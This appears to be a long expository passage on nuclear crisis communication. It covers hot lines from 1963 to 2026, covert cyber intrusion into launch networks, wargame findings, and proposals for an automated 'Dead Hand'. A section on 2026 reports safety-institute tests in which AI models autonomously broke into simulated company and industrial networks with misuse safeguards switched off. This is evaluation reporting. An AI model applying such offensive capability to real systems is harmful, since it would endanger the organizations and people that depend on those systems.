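Kim could reduce the risk by secretly giving his officers a narrower definition than the published one. For example, he might require proof of his death and a failed attempt to reach the command organization. The public threat would still deter attacks, because foreign planners would know only the broad version. Whether he has done this is unknown, so a government that accidentally bombed a nuclear communications site would have to assume it had very little time to explain.

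## Hot lines between governments

A government that has bombed the wrong site or lost control of a missile needs to explain itself quickly to the other side. It can do so over a hot line, a dedicated communication link between opposing governments or their militaries for use in a crisis. The best-known hot line connects Washington and Moscow. It has always carried written messages, and Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) explains that it was never a red telephone.

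### From the Cuban missile crisis to e-mail

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow typically took about six hours to deliver. The American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a settlement. Before the Americans could reply, a tougher message arrived demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Both governments also used unofficial channels, including television correspondents, because these were faster.

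At disarmament talks in Geneva in December 1962, the United States proposed a direct communications link with the Soviet Union. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America* (1963) on June 20, 1963. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a first step toward reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

The main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier let the operators coordinate their work and served as a backup. Each government gave the other teleprinters in its own alphabet, so that leaders could write in their own language and leave the translation to the recipient. Each also used its embassy to deliver the coding tapes needed to read its messages. The operators used each tape only once, and neither country had to reveal its more sensitive encryption methods.

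The cable was fragile even in peacetime. A Danish bulldozer operator once cut it, and so did a Finnish farmer with a plough. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, and the *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* kept the original circuits in service until the new ones worked. They also agreed that year to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to war. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America* (1984) added facsimile machines, which let leaders exchange maps and charts. Since 2008 the link has been a computer network that uses satellites and a fiber-optic cable. Leaders' messages travel by e-mail, and the operators coordinate by chat.

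Journalists sometimes confuse this link with the one between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which mainly exchange arms control notifications. On October 31, 2016, President Obama's administration used the centers' link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. NBC Philadelphia called it the "Red Phone", but Voice of America distinguished it from the line the two presidents use.

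### Why leaders write instead of speaking

Carter reported in 1985 that officials had consistently turned down proposals to add voice or video. They feared that such intimate contact in a crisis would produce subjective reactions and misunderstandings. Unlike a telephone call, a written message gives the recipient time to think and gives translators a text to check. In June 1967 a Soviet message threatened action, "including military". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained those words.

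Written messages could still be misunderstood. In 1967 American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Premier Alexei Kosygin, and they followed the answer by addressing President Johnson's first message to "Comrade Kosygin". Thompson later learned that the Russians had wondered whether the president was mocking them.

Written messages also take time. The times below are in Washington local time and come from official records of the 1967 Arab-Israeli war in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* and Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

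| Message from Kosygin | Sent | Reached Johnson | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 8, call for Israeli withdrawal | 9:48 a.m. | 10:31 a.m. | 43 minutes |
| June 8, reply about an American ship | 12:20 p.m. | 12:30 p.m. | 10 minutes |
| June 10, threat of military action | 8:48 a.m. | 9:05 a.m. | 17 minutes |
| June 10, report of an Israeli advance | 9:44 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | 21 minutes |

The threat of military action took 17 minutes to reach Johnson. In Blair's timeline of a missile attack, the president has less time than that to decide how to respond. E-mail has removed most of the transmission delay, but people still have to translate each message and draft an answer. The line is therefore much more useful in the days before a possible attack than while missiles are in flight.

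### Two uses in June 1967

The first substantive message arrived on June 5, the first day of the war. The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by June 10, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The United States supported Israel, and the Soviet Union supported Egypt and Syria.

On June 8 Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The US Navy ordered eight armed aircraft to the scene before it knew who was responsible. Soviet officers could have mistaken the flight for an American attack on Egypt. At 11:17 a.m. Johnson wrote to Kosygin that Israel had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that the aircraft's "sole purpose" was to investigate. Kosygin answered an hour later that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

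Walt Rostow told Johnson that avoiding such misinterpretation was one reason the hot line existed, and Thompson recalled that the message made a big impression on the Russians. But the documents show that Johnson's message was incomplete and out of date. The fleet had authorized its pilots to use force, "including destruction", to defend the ship, and it had ordered the aircraft back at 10:40. A State Department official had also telephoned the Soviet embassy about the flight an hour before Johnson wrote. The hot line added a direct assurance from the president to the premier, but nobody can show that Soviet forces would have reacted without it.

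On June 10, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would act independently if the fighting did not stop within hours. He said this could lead to a clash with the United States and "a grave catastrophe". Johnson's advisers worried that too polite a reply would look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm one anyway, saying that Israel had promised a ceasefire. He also approved Robert McNamara's proposal to turn the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean, knowing that Soviet submarines would report it. Meanwhile, the under secretary of state left the meeting to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire.

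The tension eased that morning as the fighting died down. Kosygin's deadline had reached Washington over the hot line in time for Johnson to press Israel, but the hot line had also carried a threat of war. Johnson replied in writing more mildly than he signaled with his ships.

Both governments had more trouble with their own communications than with the hot line. The *Liberty* was close to the coast partly because it never received two messages ordering it to stay 100 miles away. On June 6 Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer an American proposal for a ceasefire and withdrawal. Meanwhile, the Soviet representative at the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without withdrawal, which was less than Kosygin wanted.

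A similar failure led to the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. Cimbala (2012), in *On Nuclear War*, notes that Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch months in advance, but the notice never reached the responsible military officials.

### Doubt about intentions and doubt about retaliation

A hot line carries messages to an opponent, while a launch link carries orders from a government to its own forces. In the earlier comparison between striking and waiting, a hot line can lower q, the chance of being attacked anyway, if it persuades a frightened government that an alarming event was an accident or that no attack is coming. It does not change p, the chance that retaliation gets through, which a better launch link raises.

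In that comparison's acute crisis, q was 30 percent, and striking an enemy with a weak command system looked better than waiting. A message that lowered q below 20 percent would make waiting the better choice again.

An enemy planning a surprise attack would also send reassuring messages. Suppose a peaceful enemy would promise not to attack 95 percent of the time, and one about to attack would make the same promise 60 percent of the time. After receiving the promise, a government should lower q only from 30 percent to about 21 percent, which is not enough. Suppose instead that the enemy offers to do something its opponent can check, such as recalling its bombers, and that an attacker would do this only 10 percent of the time. Then q falls to about 4 percent. A hot line therefore helps most when a government uses it to point out something the other side can verify.

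### Ending a nuclear war

Governments would need a hot line to arrange a ceasefire once nuclear weapons have exploded, but it might be among the first things they lose. Carter found that every terminal in both countries was in a prime target area and relied on vulnerable land lines and satellite ground stations. The main American terminal is in the Pentagon, which also sends launch orders, so a warhead aimed at the launch link there would destroy the hot line too.

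Carter suggested high-frequency radio as a substitute, since it could connect the two sides once the ionosphere had recovered from the radio blackout. The governments would have to arrange this beforehand, presumably by agreeing on frequencies, listening times and codes to prove who was speaking.

A radio link between governments is useless if decapitation has left nobody able to order a halt. Carter saw a contradiction in American policy. In 1983 Caspar Weinberger wanted to be able to end a major war on favorable terms, while American military leaders suggested that they might attack the Soviet leadership. Sparing the Soviet leaders would leave someone to negotiate with, but they could also order retaliation.

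Leaders who survive an attack might still be unable to stop their own forces. Cimbala expects the destruction of military command to split a nuclear force into separate units, each prepared to keep firing unless told to stand down. That order might never arrive, or a commander who had seen his country destroyed might ignore it. Iran's leaders had trouble restraining their forces even in a conventional war.

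A ceasefire order is also harder to transmit than an order to retaliate, because it has to reach every unit instead of just one. Suppose each side has ten submarines, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of receiving any given order. At least one submarine on each side will almost certainly receive an order to fire. The chance that all ten on one side receive an order to stop is only 35 percent (0.9^10), and the chance that all twenty do is 12 percent. If each capital also has only a 50 percent chance of keeping both a leader and a working terminal, the chance of a complete ceasefire falls to 3 percent.

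Crews that need a new order for every launch will stop firing if their command system collapses. Under a fail-deadly arrangement, crews may start or continue firing until someone reaches them. Measures that make retaliation more certain after decapitation can therefore make the war harder to end.

Cimbala points out that surviving weapons give both governments something to bargain with, since each can still threaten the other with further destruction. He argues that, before any war starts, they should plan how to reach a ceasefire. Many strategists resist this because they think planning for deterrence to fail weakens it. The lack of a plan may deter some attackers, since a government considering a limited strike has to fear that nobody could keep it limited. But if deterrence fails anyway, millions of people could die because there is no plan for ending the war.

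### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan have used a military hot line to end fighting while both command systems were intact. The line dates from 1971 and connects the two armies' directors general of military operations.

On May 7, 2025, India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Indian director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said his side had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart. By his account, Pakistan rejected the approach and told him to expect a severe response. Several days of missile, drone and artillery attacks followed.

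On May 10 Pakistan asked for a call. India's foreign ministry said the request came through Pakistan's embassy in New Delhi at 12:37 p.m. because technical problems had kept the Pakistani side from connecting on the hot line. The two officers spoke at 3:35 p.m. and agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Each country accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire then held.

The hot line was available throughout the fighting, but it helped only after both sides wanted to stop. The United States had also been urging them to stop, and the two governments disagree about how much this mattered. The officers used the call to set the exact time to stop, and each could pass the order to forces that still obeyed him. The three-hour delay was tolerable in a conventional war but could have been far too long after a nuclear explosion.

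### When nobody answers

The United States and China agreed in November 2007 to set up a telephone line between their defense ministries, but China has since declined to use it when the United States most wanted to talk. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, had complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hot line, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

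China has also withdrawn from other military contacts to show displeasure. It canceled several sets of talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2024 its defense minister declined to meet Austin, which Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described as the first breakdown in a year. North Korea went further in April 2023, when it stopped answering even the routine daily calls on its lines with South Korea.

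Better equipment cannot compensate for a government's refusal to answer. If a line works 90 percent of the time but the other side answers only one in five of the crisis calls that reach it, a call is answered 18 percent of the time. Raising the line's reliability to 99 percent raises that figure only to about 20 percent.

Western analysts often attribute China's reluctance to a belief that a hot line is like a seat belt for a reckless driver, because it would make American crews feel safer operating ships and aircraft near the Chinese coast. This follows Schelling's argument that risk inspires caution. A government that wants its opponent to fear an accident has a reason not to answer the hot line, but if an accident then happens, both sides will have to guess what it means.

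### CATALINK

CATALINK is a proposed crisis network for leaders of nuclear-armed states and their advisers, developed by the Institute for Security and Technology. It is meant to supplement existing hot lines and to work when they fail. Leaders would exchange short messages on simple, secure devices. The network would pass each message along whatever radio or other links were still available, much as Baran's network would have routed its blocks of data around damage. Its designers favor open-source technology so that rival governments can check it for hidden weaknesses.

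A shared network could also connect governments that have no hot line to each other. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and a separate hot line for each pair would be expensive to build and maintain. During a war between two of them, the others could use the network to learn what was happening or help arrange a ceasefire.

In the early 2020s the CATALINK project was still developing technical requirements and prototypes while seeking government support. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have adopted it. It would address Carter's concern about vulnerable terminals and cables, but leaders would still have to survive, respond, and keep control of their forces.

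### The lines in 2026

Russia says its hot lines with the United States still work. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov confirmed this to the newspaper *Izvestia* in June 2026 and said that Russia would not dismantle what remained of its strategic stability arrangements with the United States (Life.ru, 2026). In October another deputy minister, Alexander Grushko, said that the emergency channel between Russia and NATO also worked and was used when needed, according to RT (2026), a Russian state broadcaster. Outsiders cannot tell how often leaders use the Washington–Moscow line, because neither government has published a full list of its uses, Voice of America notes.

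Contacts between the United States and China improved during the year. In September, China.com (2026) reported that the commander of China's Eastern Theater, which faces Taiwan, had met the American Pacific commander in Canada for their first bilateral talks. Later that month, the two countries were discussing better military communication channels ahead of President Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026).

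On November 2 and 3 the American and Chinese militaries held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). A Pentagon official responsible for China policy and a Chinese senior colonel led the talks, so the people who would have to answer a call in a crisis probably did not attend. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman saying that China valued strategic communication with the American military.

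Later in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised dialogue to reduce nuclear risks after a summit in Shenzhen (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Such meetings may make a Chinese officer more willing to answer a hot-line call after a collision near Taiwan, but China held regular talks with the American military until it broke them off in 2022.

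## Secret cyber intrusion and attacks on shared communications

A hot line helps only if governments are willing to explain what they have done. A government that has secretly broken into its opponent's launch network has a strong reason to keep quiet. Its secrecy keeps the opponent from learning about a weakness in the opponent's own network, whereas the Soviet Union's secrecy about Perimeter hid a Soviet strength.

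### Why an intruder cannot reveal its advantage

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, the political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that cyber weapons need secrecy, while nuclear weapons deter best when the enemy knows about them. Showing nuclear weapons does little to reduce their effectiveness, because no defense can reliably stop them all. The Soviet Union, for example, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites observe its bases.

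A cyber attack depends on flaws that the victim would repair if it knew about them. Stuxnet, the malicious software used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws within weeks of its discovery. An attacker who describes such a threat in enough detail to be believed also tells the victim what to fix, while a vague threat looks like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when Japan could not deter the United States by revealing that it was able to attack, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet.

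An intruder in a nuclear command system has an advantage it can use in war but not in negotiation. In a crisis, the intruder sees less need to back down. The victim still trusts its own weapons and expects the intruder to fear war as much as before, so it doesn't back down either.

Suppose that either side would lose 10 units by conceding a dispute and 100 in a nuclear war, and that war follows if neither concedes. The victim thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the intruder will give way, so it expects to lose only 5 by standing firm. But the intruder believes it has an 80 percent chance of blocking retaliation, so it expects to lose only 20 in a war. If it therefore holds firm half the time, the victim's real expected loss from standing firm is 50. The victim would concede if it knew this, but the intruder cannot tell it without losing its access to the victim's systems. Soper's *A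 Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* proposes a formal version of this contest, in which one or both players may secretly be able to stop the other's missiles before launch.

The outcome also depends on whether the victim notices anything and whether it can repair the damage. The table simplifies the possibilities that Gartzke and Lindsay set out.

| What the victim finds | If nobody has broken in | If someone has broken in |
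|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence works as usual | Both sides press on, with a high risk of war |
| A problem it cannot fix | It may give in to a bluff, or fire before it loses its weapons | It may give in, or fire before it loses its weapons |
| A problem it fixes | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

Most earlier writers worried that a government that discovers an intrusion may be frightened into using its weapons while it can. Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous, because a government that discovers its weakness might also become more willing to compromise.

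### From CANOPY WING to North Korea

Governments were interested in this kind of attack before they had modern computer networks. During the Cold War, an East German intelligence officer obtained documents that allegedly described an American program called CANOPY WING. It included ways to short-circuit equipment with tiny carbon fibers, block communications just before an attack, and send Soviet aircraft and submarines false orders in computer-simulated voices.

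Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have used such methods alone. A country whose communications had failed would restore them and then expect an attack, so disrupting them made sense only alongside a strike on its nuclear forces. The two also assume that the United States has since added cyber attacks to these methods. That is plausible, but the details of CANOPY WING remain sketchy, and an old plan does not show that a modern intrusion would work.

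In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration had started a covert program to interfere with North Korea's missiles, and that the Trump administration had inherited it. Such efforts are known as "left of launch" because they come before launch on a timeline. Gartzke and Lindsay discuss the report in *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* (Good Authority, 2017). They distinguish between sabotaging missile tests and preparing to block a real attack. They see some logic in sabotage to slow North Korea's missile program, although the country might redouble its efforts if it found out.

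The two scholars worry more about a hidden ability to block a real launch. Kim Jong Un might threaten war because he believed Washington would have to back down, while American officials believed they could stop his missiles. The scholars consider the United States and North Korea one of the most dangerous pairs of countries, because the United States is so much better at cyber operations and North Korea's arsenal is small enough to make disarming it tempting. American allies could also become alarmed if Washington took large risks and could not tell them why it was so confident.

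Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Left of Launch* (2017) points out that the newspaper could not confirm that the sabotage had any effect, and that missile tests often fail without sabotage. Russia's Bulava submarine missile failed repeatedly, apparently because of problems in Russian industry. Unless American officials had inside information about each North Korean failure, they too would have had difficulty telling whether the sabotage had worked.

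### What an intruder cannot know

Lindsay (2019) wrote that the difficulty of getting remote access to a nuclear command system and controlling it covertly "cannot be overstated". Even an intruder that manages this has to be right about several other things before it can count on escaping retaliation.

An intruder with secret access to an enemy's command network cannot be sure the access will work when it is needed. The victim may have replaced the equipment since the intruder last looked, or found the intrusion and left it in place as a trap. A realistic test would require interrupting the victim's communications, which could reveal the intrusion.

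The intruder must also have found every link that could carry the order. Breaking into one network may reveal nothing about a separate radio system and would not stop a messenger. The United States deliberately keeps several links that fail in different ways.

Finally, an intrusion can prevent retaliation only if nobody has authority to retaliate without hearing from the capital. This condition is especially awkward for an intruder, because cutting the links might help set off the retaliation it wants to prevent. Britain's letters of last resort and Perimeter both depend partly on lost contact, and North Korea threatens in law to strike if its command system is merely in danger.

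Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the cyber access works, a 70 percent chance that no other link exists, and an 80 percent chance that no standing order applies. The chance that all three conditions hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45 percent, which leaves a 55 percent risk of retaliation. Leaders who hear only about the access would put the risk at 20 percent. Even if each condition were 95 percent certain, the risk would be 14 percent, which in calm times should be enough to deter almost anyone.

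This makes a deliberate first strike based on a cyber intrusion look reckless. But the danger that Gartzke and Lindsay describe remains, because leaders can act on unjustified confidence.

### How players used a cyber weapon

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied this confidence in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbor had seized a disputed region. The researchers randomly gave teams a cyber weapon against the neighbor's nuclear command system, a known weakness in their own system, both, or neither. They described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same words, saying that an attack using either had a high probability of working, for an unknown length of time.

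No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. Of the teams that had only the cyber weapon, 82 percent used it and 21 percent used nuclear weapons. Among teams with both the weapon and the weakness, the figures were 92 and 11 percent. No team without a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons. Players had such faith in cyber weapons that just over 30 percent of the teams that had not received one wrote one into their plans anyway.

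Knowing about a weakness mostly made teams more careful. Several players said they had held back because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work. This supports Gartzke and Lindsay's view that a known weakness can encourage compromise. But some teams tried to get around the problem by automating or predelegating retaliation. One told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command system alone succeeded, a standing order that an intruder might not know about.

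The players risked nothing real, their teams had no live opponent, and only about one player in six claimed nuclear expertise. If the four groups were about the same size, the 21 percent figure represents only about six teams. The game also did not test the argument's central case, a victim unaware of its weakness, because Schneider and colleagues told the vulnerable teams about theirs. The game is better evidence that people trust a cyber weapon too much than that two governments would misjudge each other.

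### Links that carry both kinds of traffic

An attacker may also damage a nuclear command system without meaning to, because many armed forces use the same satellites, radars and cables for conventional and nuclear operations. Bracken (2020), in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3*, cites missile-warning systems as an example and fears that civilian leaders might approve "conventional" attacks on them without understanding the nuclear consequences. He wants governments to distinguish attacks intended to disrupt communications from attacks that disrupt them as a side effect.

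Bracken uses September 11, 2001, to show how large an attack's side effects can be. The hijackers were attacking symbols of American power, not the country's communications. Yet NORAD had to ask three times for someone from the Federal Aviation Administration to join an emergency conference call. The official who joined, 14 minutes after the first request, knew nothing about emergency procedures.

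The Air Force also happened to be holding a nuclear exercise, which called for loading live weapons onto B-52 bombers. One of the bases involved was Barksdale in Louisiana, where the president's aircraft landed to refuel. Vladimir Putin wanted to know why American forces were going on higher alert, but the White House could not connect him to President Bush in the air. Bracken thinks Russian intelligence had probably noticed the exercise too. In a tenser year, Moscow might have seen loaded bombers and a rising alert while it was unable to reach the president.

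Acton writes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a government might use nuclear weapons if it thought an enemy was about to disarm it, most likely in a limited way to frighten the enemy into backing down. It could also issue threats or disperse its mobile missiles, which would make nuclear use more likely later. Acton finds the fear of being disarmed already acute in China, Russia and Pakistan, and probably in North Korea too.

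In a hypothetical war over Taiwan, American missiles destroy a Chinese radar and a cable junction because they help China target American ships. The cable also carries orders to nuclear missile units. Chinese technicians then find foreign software in their missile-warning network. The Americans put it there to gather intelligence, but spying and sabotage begin with many of the same methods, so the technicians can't be sure which one it is for. Finally, the United States raises the alert level of its bombers and disperses them because it fears Chinese missiles will hit them on the ground.

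In this hypothetical example, Chinese officers start with a 2 percent estimate that an American nuclear strike is coming. The table shows how that estimate would change if they treated each event as a separate piece of evidence. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Event | Likelihood if a nuclear strike is coming | Likelihood if the war is only conventional | Chinese estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
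| Attack on the radar and cable | 90% | 60% | 3% |
| Foreign software in the warning network | 80% | 20% | 11% |
| American bombers dispersed and on alert | 90% | 30% | 27% |

Each event has a harmless or at least non-nuclear explanation, but together they bring the estimate close to 30 percent, the figure used for an acute crisis in the earlier comparison between striking and waiting. If China then dispersed its mobile missiles, American officers would in turn have to interpret that move.

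The officers are probably wrong, though, to treat the three events as separate evidence. If any large conventional campaign were certain to include the software and the bomber alert, the estimate would barely rise above 2 percent. To see this, the officers would need to know how the United States plans to fight a conventional war, which it tries to keep secret.

### Separate links and a thin line

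One remedy is to give nuclear forces their own links. If the Chinese cable had carried only conventional traffic, the officers would have learned almost nothing from its loss about whether a nuclear strike was coming. An attack on a purely nuclear cable would be much more alarming. If such an attack had a 90 percent chance of happening before a nuclear strike and a 2 percent chance in a conventional war, the officers' estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike would rise from 2 to 48 percent. Separation therefore helps only if the enemy can tell which links are nuclear and is willing to avoid them.

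Revealing the shared links also shows an enemy where to strike if it wants to disable the nuclear forces. Duplicate networks are expensive, and a government may also like sharing because an enemy who cannot separate the two kinds of traffic has to be careful with both. The argument that doubt deters applies here too, but only weakly if the attacker doesn't realize the links are shared.

*Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict* (Matteucci 2021), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends assuming that intruders will get into the network. If the United States can't afford to protect everything to the highest standard, Matteucci recommends concentrating money and expertise on a "thin line" of the most vital systems. Matteucci also wants permanent teams of specialists to attack the network as an enemy would, and one chief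 engineer responsible for all of it.

By a rough calculation, a command system with fewer parts is more likely to be free of intruders. The American system has an estimated 250 parts. If each had an independent 99 percent chance of being clean, the chance that all of them were clean would be only 8 percent. For a thin line of 25 systems, it would be 78 percent. But having fewer systems leaves fewer alternatives if one flaw affects them all. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore recommend using different kinds of equipment, since identical software would let an intruder use the same flaw everywhere. They add that a government has to let others know it can keep operating after a cyber attack, because a secret backup will not make an intruder less confident.

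The United States has also tried to deter such attacks. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, it reserved the right to answer a major non-nuclear attack on its command or warning systems with nuclear weapons. Matteucci thinks this threat might prevent a severe and open attack but is far too blunt for a quiet intrusion. The victim may not notice the intrusion or know who is responsible, and a threat to use nuclear weapons over the discovery of a piece of software would be hard to believe.

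### Agreements to leave command systems alone

Nuclear-armed states could promise not to break into one another's command systems, but such a promise would be almost impossible to verify, because an intrusion works only if the other side does not see it. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the United States would want to keep its own options even under an agreement that benefited it. Cimbala and Lowther, in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, add that Russia and China reportedly use unofficial hackers, so a government might be unable, or claim to be unable, to control everyone who could break its promise.

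The wargame is also discouraging, because most teams used their cyber weapon once the crisis grew worse, even though they were vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

A promise to refrain from visible acts, such as bombing ground stations on an agreed list or interfering with warning satellites, could still have some value because each side could see whether the other was keeping it. But the list would have to name sensitive sites, and a country losing a conventional war would be tempted to attack any shared system that was helping its enemy.

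Bracken wants war plans to estimate damage to communications, as they now estimate civilian casualties, so that leaders know the likely damage before they approve a strike. He does not propose banning attacks on communications, because armed forces expect to make them in any war. Gartzke and Lindsay similarly want the president and the defense secretary to understand and authorize any cyber operation against a nuclear command system. A country can adopt either measure without an enemy's cooperation, but both depend on planners knowing which links the enemy uses for nuclear command and control. Finding out may require the kind of spying that alarms the other side.

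A government can also examine its own weaknesses without waiting for an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new reviews of nuclear safeguards in every nuclear-armed country.

### AI hacking in 2026

AI systems became much better at breaking into networks during 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the British government's AI Security Institute. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. This network had stronger defenses, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

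Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the safeguards against misuse, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's cyber security agency nevertheless told organizations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

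The institute has tested attacks on industrial control systems as well as office networks. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But no published test has covered a nuclear command system, which may include old equipment, isolated networks and staff trained to look for intruders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. An intruder in a launch network might also have to stay hidden for months, and the model's evasion score was 52 percent, almost the same as its predecessor's 51 percent.

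In the earlier example, suppose AI raised the chance that the access works from 80 to 95 percent and changed nothing else. The chance of blocking retaliation would rise from 45 to 53 percent, which still leaves a 47 percent risk of retaliation. An attacker can't use better hacking tools to learn about a letter in a submarine's safe. Defenders can also use the same AI models to find and repair flaws first, although a military command system may take much longer to update than a company network.

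The larger change may be that more states can attempt such an intrusion. In 2016 Gartzke and Lindsay thought that only a few states with mature intelligence agencies could carry one out. They considered India and Pakistan somewhat less stable than two strong cyber powers, but thought each might lack the skill to exploit the other's weaknesses. Cheap, capable AI models make that limit less dependable, and either government could now become overconfident after a successful intrusion, even if its access would fail in a war.

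## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command

A government can use artificial intelligence (AI) in its own command system as well as against an enemy's. In the most extreme use, software would order nuclear retaliation without a human decision. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States might need such a system because new weapons would soon leave a president too little time to decide.

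### The proposal for an American "Dead Hand"

Lowther and McGiffin expected newer weapons to give even less warning than ballistic missiles do. They quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at about five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected the missiles.

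Under one proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would detect an attack, match it to one of the approved responses and send the order. This would combine a standing order with automatic launch under attack. The Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, waited for nuclear explosions and, by most accounts, left the launch decision to a crew.

Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to absorb a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to Russia and China, whose leaders would then face the same time pressure and might agree to limits. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in all three, and in AI, and wrote that their main concern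 was the shrinking decision time, whichever solution the country chose. They renewed the argument in March 2024 in the War on the Rocks article "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever".

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the threat had hardly changed. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could surprise Washington, but that has been true for decades. O'Brien preferred cheaper precautions, such as mobile command posts, letters of last resort for American submarines, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

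Automation would not solve the problem of stealthy missiles either, because software can respond only to an attack that sensors have detected. If a cruise missile reached Washington undetected, the explosion would be the first evidence of the attack, and the automated system would need to survive it, as Perimeter's bunker was built to do.

The proposal's critics worried most about accidents. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) reports that Tom Nichols, of the US Naval War College, attacked the idea largely because it might start a nuclear war by mistake. If an automated system had a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake in a given year, and a mistaken war would be as bad as a deliberate one, the system would reduce the overall danger only if it lowered the chance of an enemy attack by more than one percentage point. It could do so in an acute crisis, when the chance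 of attack might be 30 percent, but not when that chance was only 1 percent, even if it deterred every attack. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter off in normal times, but a system meant to answer a surprise attack within six minutes would have to be on all the time.

O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with the evidence available in a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. In a crisis, an enemy would try to feed the system false data, and fighting would destroy some of its sensors. AI systems now handle incomplete and ambiguous material much better than they did in 2019. But engineers still cannot train or test them on data from a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one.

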